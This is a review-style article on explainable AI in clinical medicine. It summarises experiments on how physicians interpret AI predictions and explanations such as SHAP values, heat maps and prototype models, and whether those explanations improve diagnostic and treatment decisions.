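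Babic and colleagues therefore want clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices, that measure how a model performs when its intended users work with it. This would be a demanding standard, since most such devices in the United States at the time had reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a trial. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the prediction changes. This works on any model and shows its actual response, which a SHAP chart does not.

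The comparison with drugs is central to this position. Many doctors don't know the details of the trials behind a drug, but they can reasonably rely on its approval. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London similarly argued that medicine already depends on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that a model can have both a thorough evaluation and an explanation. They also think clinical models are less like drugs than like X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because someone has to recognise when the machine is going wrong. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date. An explanation could let developers reject an implausible model before a trial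 begins.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) objects that critics hold software to a higher standard than people. Experts' explanations often differ from how they reached their judgement, yet colleagues find them useful. Hatherley and colleagues argue that an inexact explanation can still help a doctor predict how a model's output will change when the inputs change. Explanations don't always help in this way, as Günther and colleagues found with SHAP values for age.

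The pneumonia project is the best argument against relying on validation alone. Testing on held-out records would have confirmed the asthma pattern, and a trial could have exposed the danger only after some asthmatic patients had gone home without needed care. Reading an interpretable model revealed the danger in advance.

In other cases, such as the first Epic model, validation was more useful. The argument for relying on validation is stronger for images, where heat maps have done poorly in tests, than for tables, where an interpretable model is often available with little loss of accuracy.

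Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about scarce resources. For rationing dialysis machines by predicted kidney damage, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, because patients are owed a clear account of how the hospital chooses. The cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was also used to allocate scarce help, and a plain statement that its score predicted spending would have given doctors a reason to question it.

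## Experiments on how clinicians understand predictions and explanations

Researchers can test what clinicians take a prediction to mean by asking them how likely a disease is before and after they see the prediction. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) did this with 372 primary care physicians in Denmark in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*. They gave some physicians a result from an AI tool and the others an equally accurate result from a familiar test.

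### The same result labelled as AI or as a dipstick

The physicians came from more than a fifth of Danish primary care clinics and took part online in late 2025. The invitation did not mention AI. Each physician read six short descriptions of women aged 22 to 35 with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, such as burning during urination. For each patient, they estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result, chosen at random, and answered both questions again.

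The result came from a urine dipstick, a quick, routine test for signs of white blood cells, for 193 physicians and from a hypothetical AI tool for the other 179. The tool used the patient's medical history and dipstick result to predict what a laboratory culture would show. Huang and colleagues told both groups that the result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so it should have changed their estimates equally.

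The correct change follows from how often each result appears in patients with and without an infection:

odds after the result = odds before × (share of infected patients with this result ÷ share of uninfected patients with it)

A positive result appears in 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones, so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result appears in 20% of infected patients and 60% of uninfected ones, so it divides the odds by three. A physician who starts at a 50% probability of infection, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to 67% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one. A physician who starts at 20% should move to 33% after a positive result and 8% after a negative one. The negative result is stronger evidence because the test misses few infections but gives many false alarms.

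The dipstick changed physicians' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points and the AI tool by 10.9, which is 41% less. Much of the gap came from physicians who barely responded to the AI. About 34% of physicians who saw the AI tool changed their estimate by less than three points for at least four of the six patients, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much weight physicians gave to positive and negative results. By these estimates, physicians who started at 50% would on average have moved to the following probabilities:

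| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| AI tool, all physicians | 65% | 35% |
| AI tool, without the physicians who mostly ignored it | 71% | 30% |

Physicians came close to the correct answers with the dipstick but gave too little weight to negative results from the AI tool, even after excluding those who mostly ignored the tool. They treated positive and negative AI results as equally strong evidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because doctors learn in training that a dipstick test showing no white blood cells helps to rule out infection, but have no such rule for a new AI tool. If so, stating a tool's sensitivity and specificity is not enough to make doctors use them correctly. Fear of missing an infection might also have contributed, although physicians still accepted negative dipstick results.

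Before the experiment, the physicians estimated the dipstick's sensitivity at 76% and its specificity at 50% on average, both slightly below the figures they then received, so they had not simply overrated the test. When asked what they had considered, those who ignored the AI were more likely to say that they distrusted it or could not see how it worked. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet". Those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it. Nobody mentioned legal liability, but malpractice cases are very rare in Denmark, so doctors elsewhere might answer differently.

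Physicians' age, sex and familiarity with generative AI did not predict whether they used the tool, and several measures of how well their clinics prescribed antibiotics did not either. Physicians in clinics that relied heavily on telephone consultations were less likely to use it, but there were 25 such comparisons, so some differences could be due to chance.

The effect on antibiotic prescribing was less certain than the effect on beliefs. Among physicians who had planned to prescribe, 40% cancelled the prescription after a negative dipstick, and the share was about 15 percentage points lower after a negative AI result. This comparison includes only 210 decisions. Overall, physicians prescribed antibiotics in 13.6% of cases after a negative dipstick and about 4 percentage points more often after a negative AI result, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Prescribing after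 a positive result did not clearly differ between the dipstick and the AI.

The physicians encountered the AI tool only once and never learned whether it had been right. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists reading lung scans rejected AI less often with feedback, though they did not stop entirely. Scepticism on first use may therefore be a poor guide to what doctors do after a year with a tool.

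### Overlapping evidence

The same physicians then assessed three more patients, all with mild symptoms. This time they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and the two always agreed. Huang and colleagues told 177 physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result and 195 that it had not. If the AI has already made good use of the dipstick result, seeing that result separately adds no diagnostic information.

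In one version, a positive dipstick doubled the odds of infection, and a positive AI result tripled them because the AI had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. A physician whose initial estimate was 20% should have moved to 43% if the AI had already used the dipstick, and to 60% if it had not. Physicians changed their estimates by about 21 points on average whichever description they read, with a difference of only 0.2 points between the two groups.

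This resembles the error that Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. But ignoring an overlap does not always mean reacting too strongly, as the weights that physicians gave to the evidence show. A weight of 1 is correct, and a higher one means that they changed their estimates too much:

| | Two positive results | Two negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians told that the AI had used the dipstick | 1.28 | 0.91 |
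| Physicians told that it had not | 0.76 | 0.57 |

Physicians reacted too strongly only when the AI result and the dipstick were both positive and the AI had already used the dipstick. They reacted too weakly when the two results were separate evidence. The experiment therefore shows that physicians did not adjust for the overlap, but only the positive results support the claim that they counted the dipstick twice.

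When patients had the same symptoms, physicians prescribed antibiotics in 8.5% of cases after seeing only a positive AI result, and in about 17% when they also saw the positive dipstick result that the AI had already used. The cases with both results always came later in the survey, so the order may have contributed to the difference.

More than three-quarters of the physicians said it was important to see the dipstick result separately, although fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI. Many explanations would show it separately, because a feature attribution lists individual findings, often ones the doctor already knows. If a SHAP chart lists a positive dipstick as a main reason for a prediction, the chart could remind the doctor that the model has already used the result, or the doctor could mistake the result for further evidence. In this experiment, telling physicians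 directly that the AI had used the dipstick result made almost no difference, so a bar on a chart may not help much either.

### A false classification that outlasted the evidence

The Danish physicians gave the AI too little weight on average. By contrast, physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) kept following an AI classification even though their own patients' outcomes contradicted it.

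Vinas and colleagues ran two experiments with 223 people in total, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. All of them said they worked as doctors. They averaged about 12 years' experience, and general medicine was the most common specialty.

Each physician imagined using an unproven drug to treat 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw only the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Recovery rates did not depend on the label. In the experiment with an effective drug (105 physicians), 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the experiment with a useless drug (118 physicians), 70% recovered with or without it.

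At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group of patients from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug, which was 50 for the effective drug and 0 for the useless one.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
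| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels at first, because they had no other information about the patients and no reason to doubt the AI. The mistake was to believe, after 60 patients, that the two groups responded differently. In the experiment with the useless drug, it was also a mistake to believe that the drug worked at all.

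The physicians' own choices made the mistake easier to make. With the useless drug, a typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, of whom about 16 recovered, and about 11 of the others, of whom about 8 recovered. The recovery rates were about the same, but the physician had twice as many successes to remember in the first group. Physicians who gave the useless drug more often also tended to rate it as more effective, though Vinas and colleagues point out that this correlation does not prove that giving the drug more often caused the higher ratings.

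Physicians could discover that the drug was useless only by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. Usually only six or seven of the patients labelled highly sensitive were untreated. About 19 of those labelled less sensitive were untreated, which was enough for a reasonable comparison. Physicians still gave the drug an average rating of 47 there, so a shortage of evidence doesn't fully explain why they overrated it.

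These experiments do not show whether physicians trust AI more than other sources, because every physician saw AI labels and there was no comparison group that saw a colleague's labels or no labels. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern in members of the public, who were not told that the classification came from an AI. In the experiment with the effective drug, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

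Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was far simpler than medical practice. Real doctors know much more about their patients, which could help them notice a bad classification. But they learn the outcomes later and less reliably, and they seldom see 60 similar patients in a row, which could make a false classification even harder to detect.

### Why the two results differ

The Danish physicians had formed their own view of each patient before they saw the AI result, and they knew that the AI was often wrong. The physicians treating the invented disease had only the AI's classification. One explanation that fits both results is that people revise their starting point too little, whether it is their own judgement, as for the Danish physicians, or the AI's classification, as for the others. Neither team tested this explanation. A test would need to vary whether physicians saw the AI's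 output before or after the other evidence.

The tasks also measured different things. Huang and colleagues measured how far a single result changed physicians' views of one patient, whereas Vinas and colleagues measured what physicians learned from a series of outcomes. A doctor could be sceptical of an unfamiliar alert and still fail to notice, over several months, that it is not useful.

An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. In Denmark, a third of the physicians ignored the AI, but those who used it reacted slightly too strongly to positive results, as the 71% in the earlier table shows. A display that increases physicians' trust in a tool could help those who ignore it but worsen the judgments of those who already give its positive results too much weight.

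The errors led to both overtreatment and undertreatment. The Danish physicians were slow to cancel antibiotics after a negative AI result, and the physicians in the other study gave a useless drug to most patients labelled highly sensitive. But when the drug worked, they withheld it from 44% of the patients labelled less sensitive, who would have benefited as much as the rest. Neither team showed physicians an explanation of an individual prediction, so only other experiments can show whether people interpret such explanations correctly.

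### Reading SHAP values on a sepsis tool

In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) tested 30 clinicians, 15 nurses and 15 "providers" (an American term for doctors and other staff who diagnose and prescribe). The tool was the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a random forest that uses up to 22 measurements, according to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*. Each clinician completed eight assessments based on real patients' data, and saw the tool's display both with and without SHAP values. The SHAP values were interventional, so they gave no credit to inputs that the model does not use.

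Clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, including the five in which they misread the values, they reported that the values improved their understanding of how the tool had reached its result. All 30 clinicians preferred the display with SHAP values.

The significance of the 98% figure depends on what counts as a correct interpretation. Clinicians can easily see from a bar chart that lactate raised a patient's score more than temperature did, but it is harder to recognise that this does not show that lactate causes the patient's risk, or that the bars would change if the patient were compared with a different reference patient.

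A clinician could also understand the SHAP values and still misread the prediction, by assuming that a "high" result means the patient probably has sepsis. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, report that a "high" result on this tool multiplies the odds of sepsis by 2.1. A positive dipstick multiplied the odds of infection by about as much in the Danish experiment. A "high" result would move a patient with a 20% chance of sepsis to about 34%. A "very high" result multiplies the odds by 8.3 and would move the same patient to 67%.

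Many of the same people, including Watson, wrote both the development paper for the Sepsis ImmunoScore and the test of its SHAP display, so the test was not independent of the tool's developers. When the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the tool, MedTech Dive reported that it comes from Prenosis, a Chicago company. The result could still be right, but the overlap is a good reason for an outside team to repeat the test with harder questions.

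### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Researchers can make the questions harder by including some that the explanation cannot answer. Xuan, Small and colleagues did this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 members of the British public. None took part as clinicians, and 79% said they knew little or nothing about machine learning.

The participants read about models that predicted whether a person had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each person saw four kinds of explanation:

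- a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall;
- a map of how one person's prediction would change if two inputs varied and the rest stayed the same;
- a counterfactual;
- the whole model, either as a decision tree or as a logistic regression equation with its weights.

The models were simple and the explanations matched them exactly, so any misunderstanding came from the reader and not from poor fidelity.

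For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed how important each input was, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. The correct answer to a statement such as "a higher body mass index (BMI) and more insulin would raise the predicted risk" was therefore "impossible to infer".

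When the explanation contained the answer, 85% of participants answered correctly with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the whole model. When it didn't, the best result was 39%, for counterfactuals, while random guessing among the three options would give 33%. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer to four of each person's eight questions, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average.

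Participants who understood what an explanation contained were no better at recognising what it left out. They most often over-interpreted the bar chart and the map, which they also found easiest to understand. With the bar chart and the whole model, participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident in their answer than those who recognised that they could not tell, so confidence was a poor guide to understanding.

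The format of the test may explain some of this. People may expect every quiz question to have a definite answer, and the questions differed between explanations, so some may have been harder than others. But when Xuan and colleagues showed participants the whole model, only half could work out what it would do, which supports the objection that an interpretable model can still confuse its readers.

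Clinicians might do better, since they have more training in statistics and participants with more education did somewhat better in this experiment. But their medical knowledge could also mislead them. The bar chart doesn't show whether a high BMI raised or lowered the predicted risk of diabetes. A doctor knows that a high BMI raises the actual risk, so he or she could easily assume that it also raised the prediction. That assumption could be wrong, and a doctor checking a prediction for errors needs to know how the model used BMI.

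### Charts, text and the feeling of understanding

People can find an explanation clearer without understanding it better. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) measured both perceived clarity and actual understanding, using QCancer, a British calculator that estimates a patient's risk of having cancer. They tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, but no sample of practising clinicians.

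Rago and colleagues had participants read about invented patients with possible cancer of the stomach or oesophagus and showed them the predicted risk with an explanation. Some explanations were SHAP charts. Others used Occlusion-1, a simpler method that replaces one of the patient's values with that of a healthy reference patient and measures how much the prediction changes. The Occlusion-1 results appeared either as a chart or as a list of sentences.

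Rago and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding from 0 to 10, and then to choose the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. Guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time. The table shows the study's reported odds as approximate percentages.

| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding: SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Felt understanding: Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
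| Felt understanding: Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| Correct meaning chosen: SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Correct meaning chosen: Occlusion-1 | 24% | 39% |

Both groups felt they understood the Occlusion-1 text better than the SHAP chart. But neither group was significantly better at choosing the correct meaning for Occlusion-1 than for SHAP, and only the students' score of 39% was reliably above chance.

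Participants were much better at identifying the most important input, which 86% of the students and 72% of the public named correctly for at least three of the four patients they saw. They could see which bar was longest without knowing what its length measured. The same display can therefore produce very high or very low comprehension scores, depending on whether the test covers which input is most important or what bar length means.

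One of the invented patients was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer calculated her risk as 31.9%, and according to the text, difficulty swallowing had increased it by 30.793%. Occlusion-1 measures changes in percentage points, so without that symptom her predicted risk would have been about 1%. A reader could easily mistake the 30.793% for a relative increase of about a third.

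The other figures are confusing too. Age accounted for 28.7 points, indigestion for 22.1, smoking for 17.7 and loss of appetite for 11.3, while her BMI subtracted 2.2. Together with difficulty swallowing, they add up to about 108 points, although her whole risk was only 31.9%. Each figure is correct. The total exceeds her risk because the risk factors reinforce one another, so removing any one of them removes much of the risk. The figures are not shares of a total, but a list of percentages doesn't make that obvious. SHAP values do add up to the difference from the reference patient, but their definition is more complicated.

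The test of meaning may have been too strict. One of the descriptions counted as wrong, "The portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", is close to what SHAP calculates, so the score may underestimate how much someone who chose it understood. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too difficult.

Rago and colleagues also suggest that people felt they understood Occlusion-1 better because they preferred text. The public rated the text significantly higher than the chart of the same results, but the medical students rated the two about equally, so the experiment gives little reason to replace charts with text for medical students. The experiment did not test a text version of SHAP, because the researchers could not find a wording that was both faithful and easy to follow.

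How well clinicians feel they understand an explanation may also be a poor measure of how it affects their decisions. Rago and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on prescribing in which doctors' self-reported understanding of the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them.

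## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

An experiment on explanations needs a group of clinicians who see only the prediction. If researchers compare clinicians who see both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who see neither, they can't tell whether the prediction or the explanation made the difference.

The results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. It may be acceptance (how often clinicians follow the model's advice), trust (what clinicians say they think of the model), or accuracy (how often clinicians' final decisions are right). An explanation can raise acceptance and trust without improving accuracy, because clinicians may also accept more of the model's mistakes.

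### Heat maps on biased models

In a 2023 trial published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps keep a biased model from misleading clinicians. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians judged how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

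Every clinician first assessed two patients without AI and then six with a model's ratings. The ratings for three of the six came from a standard model that the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and the ratings for the other three came from a model that they had biased on purpose. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see heat maps as well, and the other 231 saw only the ratings.

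Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article in the radiology trade press, gives their accuracy with each model:

| | Ratings alone | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2) and by 4.4 points with them (2.0 to 6.9). The intervals overlap so much that the 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them.

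Calculated before rounding, the heat maps recovered 2.3 of the lost points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have given some protection or done slight harm. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than without AI.

One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age from the X-ray and then presented its output as a pneumonia rating, so its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. The University of Michigan reproduces one of these maps for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The map highlights the bones and areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

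This was a favourable test for heat maps because the model's flaw was in a place where a map could show it. But the map did not show age, so to find the flaw clinicians had to notice that the colour lay over bone, guess that the model was responding to bone density, and remember that bone density falls with age. Jabbour says the difficulty is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

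Many of the clinicians were also not looking for bias. According to AuntMinnie, 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and only 31.6% had used clinical decision support tools before. The wrong diagnosis was believable, since an 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia. An oddly placed heat map doesn't reliably mean that the prediction is wrong, as those for tubes and pacemakers showed.

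The researchers chose how biased to make their models, so the 11.3-point loss is not an estimate of the harm that models in use are doing. Each clinician also saw only three biased ratings, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. On a ward, though, clinicians would have less time to think, and Rohan Khera and colleagues wrote in an accompanying editorial that time pressure would probably make such errors worse.

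### Why experiments need wrong advice

If Jabbour and colleagues had tested only the standard model, their results would have looked mildly encouraging for heat maps. This problem is more serious in studies that show clinicians only correct advice. In an invented example, researchers test two displays with clinicians who are choosing between two diagnoses. One display makes all advice more persuasive, and the other helps clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

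| | Clinicians follow correct advice | Clinicians follow wrong advice | Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 80% | 50% | 74% | 65% |
| Persuasive display | 90% | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| Informative display | 90% | 30% | 86% | 80% |

A study with only correct advice could not distinguish the two displays, because both would raise accuracy from 80% to 90%. To detect the problem, researchers have to include wrong advice and report its results separately from those for correct advice. Overall accuracy can hide it. When the AI is right 80% of the time, the persuasive display raises overall accuracy by six points even though clinicians accept more of the AI's errors.

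*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a recent trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. In 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised readers (other physicians and medical trainees) looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. They worked without AI, with predictions alone, and with predictions plus annotations drawn on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases, and the trial's headline result leaves out the cases where it was wrong.

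When the AI was right and its advice came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A reader who is right 70% of the time unaided would then be right about 81% of the time. But the readers without AI had neither the annotations nor the prediction, so the correct prediction alone might have produced most of the gain. Yesil gives only one result comparing annotated advice with plain predictions, which is that readers rated the annotated advice slightly more useful. Readers' opinions of usefulness don't support the article's title.

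Yesil also reports that readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Apparently an earlier version of the study was titled *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. However, out of 50 pieces of advice, 40 would be right and 10 wrong, so readers had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. Rejecting a tenth of the correct advice would lead to four mistakes, the same number as accepting four-tenths of the wrong advice. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance could easily become the larger problem.

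### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

The clearest gain over plain predictions comes from Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. Dermatologists tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles by looking for established visual features. The researchers used images that dermatologists had annotated to train a system to name these features and mark where they appeared on the magnified image of the skin. A heat map highlights areas without naming the features in them.

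Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and later with the diagnosis and an explanation. A webcam tracked eye movements in one group, and a dedicated device tracked them in the other. The results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | Dermatologists | Diagnosis alone | With explanation | p-value |
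|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Dedicated device | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |
| Both groups | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |

The overall gain of 2.8 points amounts to roughly one more correct answer for every two dermatologists. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Years of experience did not predict who would benefit. The gain in the smaller group was not statistically significant, but it was similar to the gain in the larger one, so the smaller group probably had too few people to confirm it.

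The dermatologists always read the images without explanations first, then read the same images with them. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first reading could have influenced the second, but cite research in which physicians were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. That makes memory a less likely cause of any difference, but the dermatologists may also have become more practised at the task or been more careful the second time. If half of them had seen the explanations first, the researchers could have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations.

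The dermatologists could also have improved by copying the AI more often. On held-out images from the same sources as its training data, the AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 79.9% for the dermatologists when they had its plain advice. Their agreement with the AI rose slightly, from about 86% to 87% of the 753 diagnoses in the eye-movement analysis. Copying the AI would work less well elsewhere, because its balanced accuracy fell to 76.9% on images from a clinic that had supplied no training data.

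The eye movements suggest that dermatologists did not accept the advice without looking. Their eyes rested on more points when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, both with the diagnosis alone (an average of 19.6 versus 14.2) and with explanations (22.7 versus 16.7). The averages may be higher with explanations only because there was more on the screen to look at, and the researchers note that eye tracking can't show why someone looked at something.

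The explanations may not have reflected how the AI reached its diagnoses. An earlier version of the system, trained only on annotated images, did not work well enough on new ones, so the researchers added a separate output for the diagnosis that could also learn from images without annotations. The two outputs share most of a network, but the named feature does not have to be the reason for the diagnosis. The explanation may therefore have helped mainly by pointing out something real in the image, as a colleague might.

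In that case the explanation could still help patients, but would be less useful for finding faults in the AI. Diagnosis in the experiment was also easier than in a clinic in some ways and harder in others. Half of the lesions were melanomas, whereas most lesions in practice are clearly harmless. The dermatologists also had no information about the patients.

The same group found a gain that was not statistically significant in a similar earlier experiment. Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Participants in the earlier experiment also had to rate their confidence and trust, and they were shown some low-confidence explanations. The new display showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, which was more likely to be correct and took less time to read.

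### Ten clinicians and a prototype model

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) shows that an average can hide large differences between people. Nine sonographers (who perform ultrasound scans) and one obstetric doctor estimated the age of a fetus from each of 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The model was a prototype model, which explains its estimate by comparing the fetus to a similar earlier one, such as one of 30 weeks, with heat maps marking the areas it compared.

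The researchers measured reliance with a figure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model predicts 220 and the sonographer then changes the estimate to 213, the weight is 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65. A weight of 0 means that the sonographer ignored the model, and 1 means that they adopted its estimate.

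Giving the model's estimate a high weight is good only if the model is more accurate than the sonographer. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also counted how often sonographers relied on the model appropriately, treating the model as right when its estimate was closer to the truth than the sonographer's own.

| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
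| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The model's estimates clearly helped. Adding the explanations had only one statistically significant effect, a small rise in confidence. The researchers had expected explanations to increase trust, but if anything it went down.

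Participants reacted very differently. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model every time in both stages, so the explanations could not increase their agreement. In written comments, some participants said the explanations had improved their trust and understanding, while others found them "very confusing". Nicolson and colleagues suspect that trust fell for people whose own way of judging an image did not match what the model showed them.

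Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to become more accurate, unlike in the prescribing experiment mentioned earlier, where doctors' reports were a poor guide to how much explanations had influenced them. But nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, such as age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use this information to decide which staff should see explanations.

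Ten people are too few to show whether the explanations reduced error. A rough 95% interval for the change, based on the reported spread of results, runs from about 4 days worse to 7 days better. The statistical test also treated the two stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a consistent change harder to detect.

The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally work out fetal age by measuring the fetus, and here they had to judge it by eye. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so they would have done better on average by copying its estimates. In the final stage, they failed to rely on a better estimate from the model about twice as often as they relied on a worse one.

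### Acceptance and confidence without a clear gain in accuracy

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) shows that results depend heavily on which outcome is measured. In the study, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions before and after seeing the system's advice. The advice gave the result alone, with SHAP values, or with a clinical explanation, and each form covered six patient descriptions.

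Clinicians accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than with the result alone or with SHAP. Those who reported more trust and satisfaction, or found the system easier to use, also accepted more of the advice. The experiment compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not accuracy. The clinical explanation might have helped clinicians recognise good advice, or it might have made any advice sound more authoritative. The persuasive and informative displays in the invented example would both have increased acceptance.

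Predictions often improve accuracy much more than explanations do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of experiments and surveys, includes a neurosurgery study with 35 readers. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The heat maps added 0.8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect in this study.

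In He, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians' confidence rose more clearly than their accuracy. Eight clinicians in China chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes without AI, with a model's recommended dose, and with the dose and an explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. Error was the distance from the dose that three specialists had agreed on.

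| | No AI | Recommended dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Clinicians were significantly more accurate with the dose and explanation than with no AI. The difference between the dose with an explanation and the dose alone was not significant, so the result does not show that the explanation caused the improvement. The improvement was mostly among the four less experienced clinicians. With four people in each group, one or two could account for much of the difference between the groups.

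### When the explanation is wrong

He and colleagues also tested faulty explanations. For ten patients, they kept the model's recommended dose but shuffled its reasons, so that each input appeared with another input's contribution. Experts then checked that none of the shuffled reasons made medical sense. The clinicians did not know the explanations were faulty.

The explanations helped less and in some cases became harmful, especially for the less experienced clinicians. So clinicians do respond to the content of an explanation, not just its presence. It is harder to say whether they responded well. The researchers reported a single benefit score that combined accuracy and confidence. A doctor who sensibly became less sure of the dose after reading a nonsensical explanation would lower that score. And if the recommended dose was good, a doctor who rejected it because of the bad explanation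 would make a worse decision for an understandable reason.

In the *JAMA* study, the model's advice was wrong and the heat map showed fairly accurately why, whereas in the insulin study the explanation was wrong but the dose came from the same model as before. A hospital could face either problem, and a display that protects against one may not protect against the other. Doctors who learn to distrust advice whenever its explanation looks strange will catch some bad advice but also reject good advice with a bad explanation.

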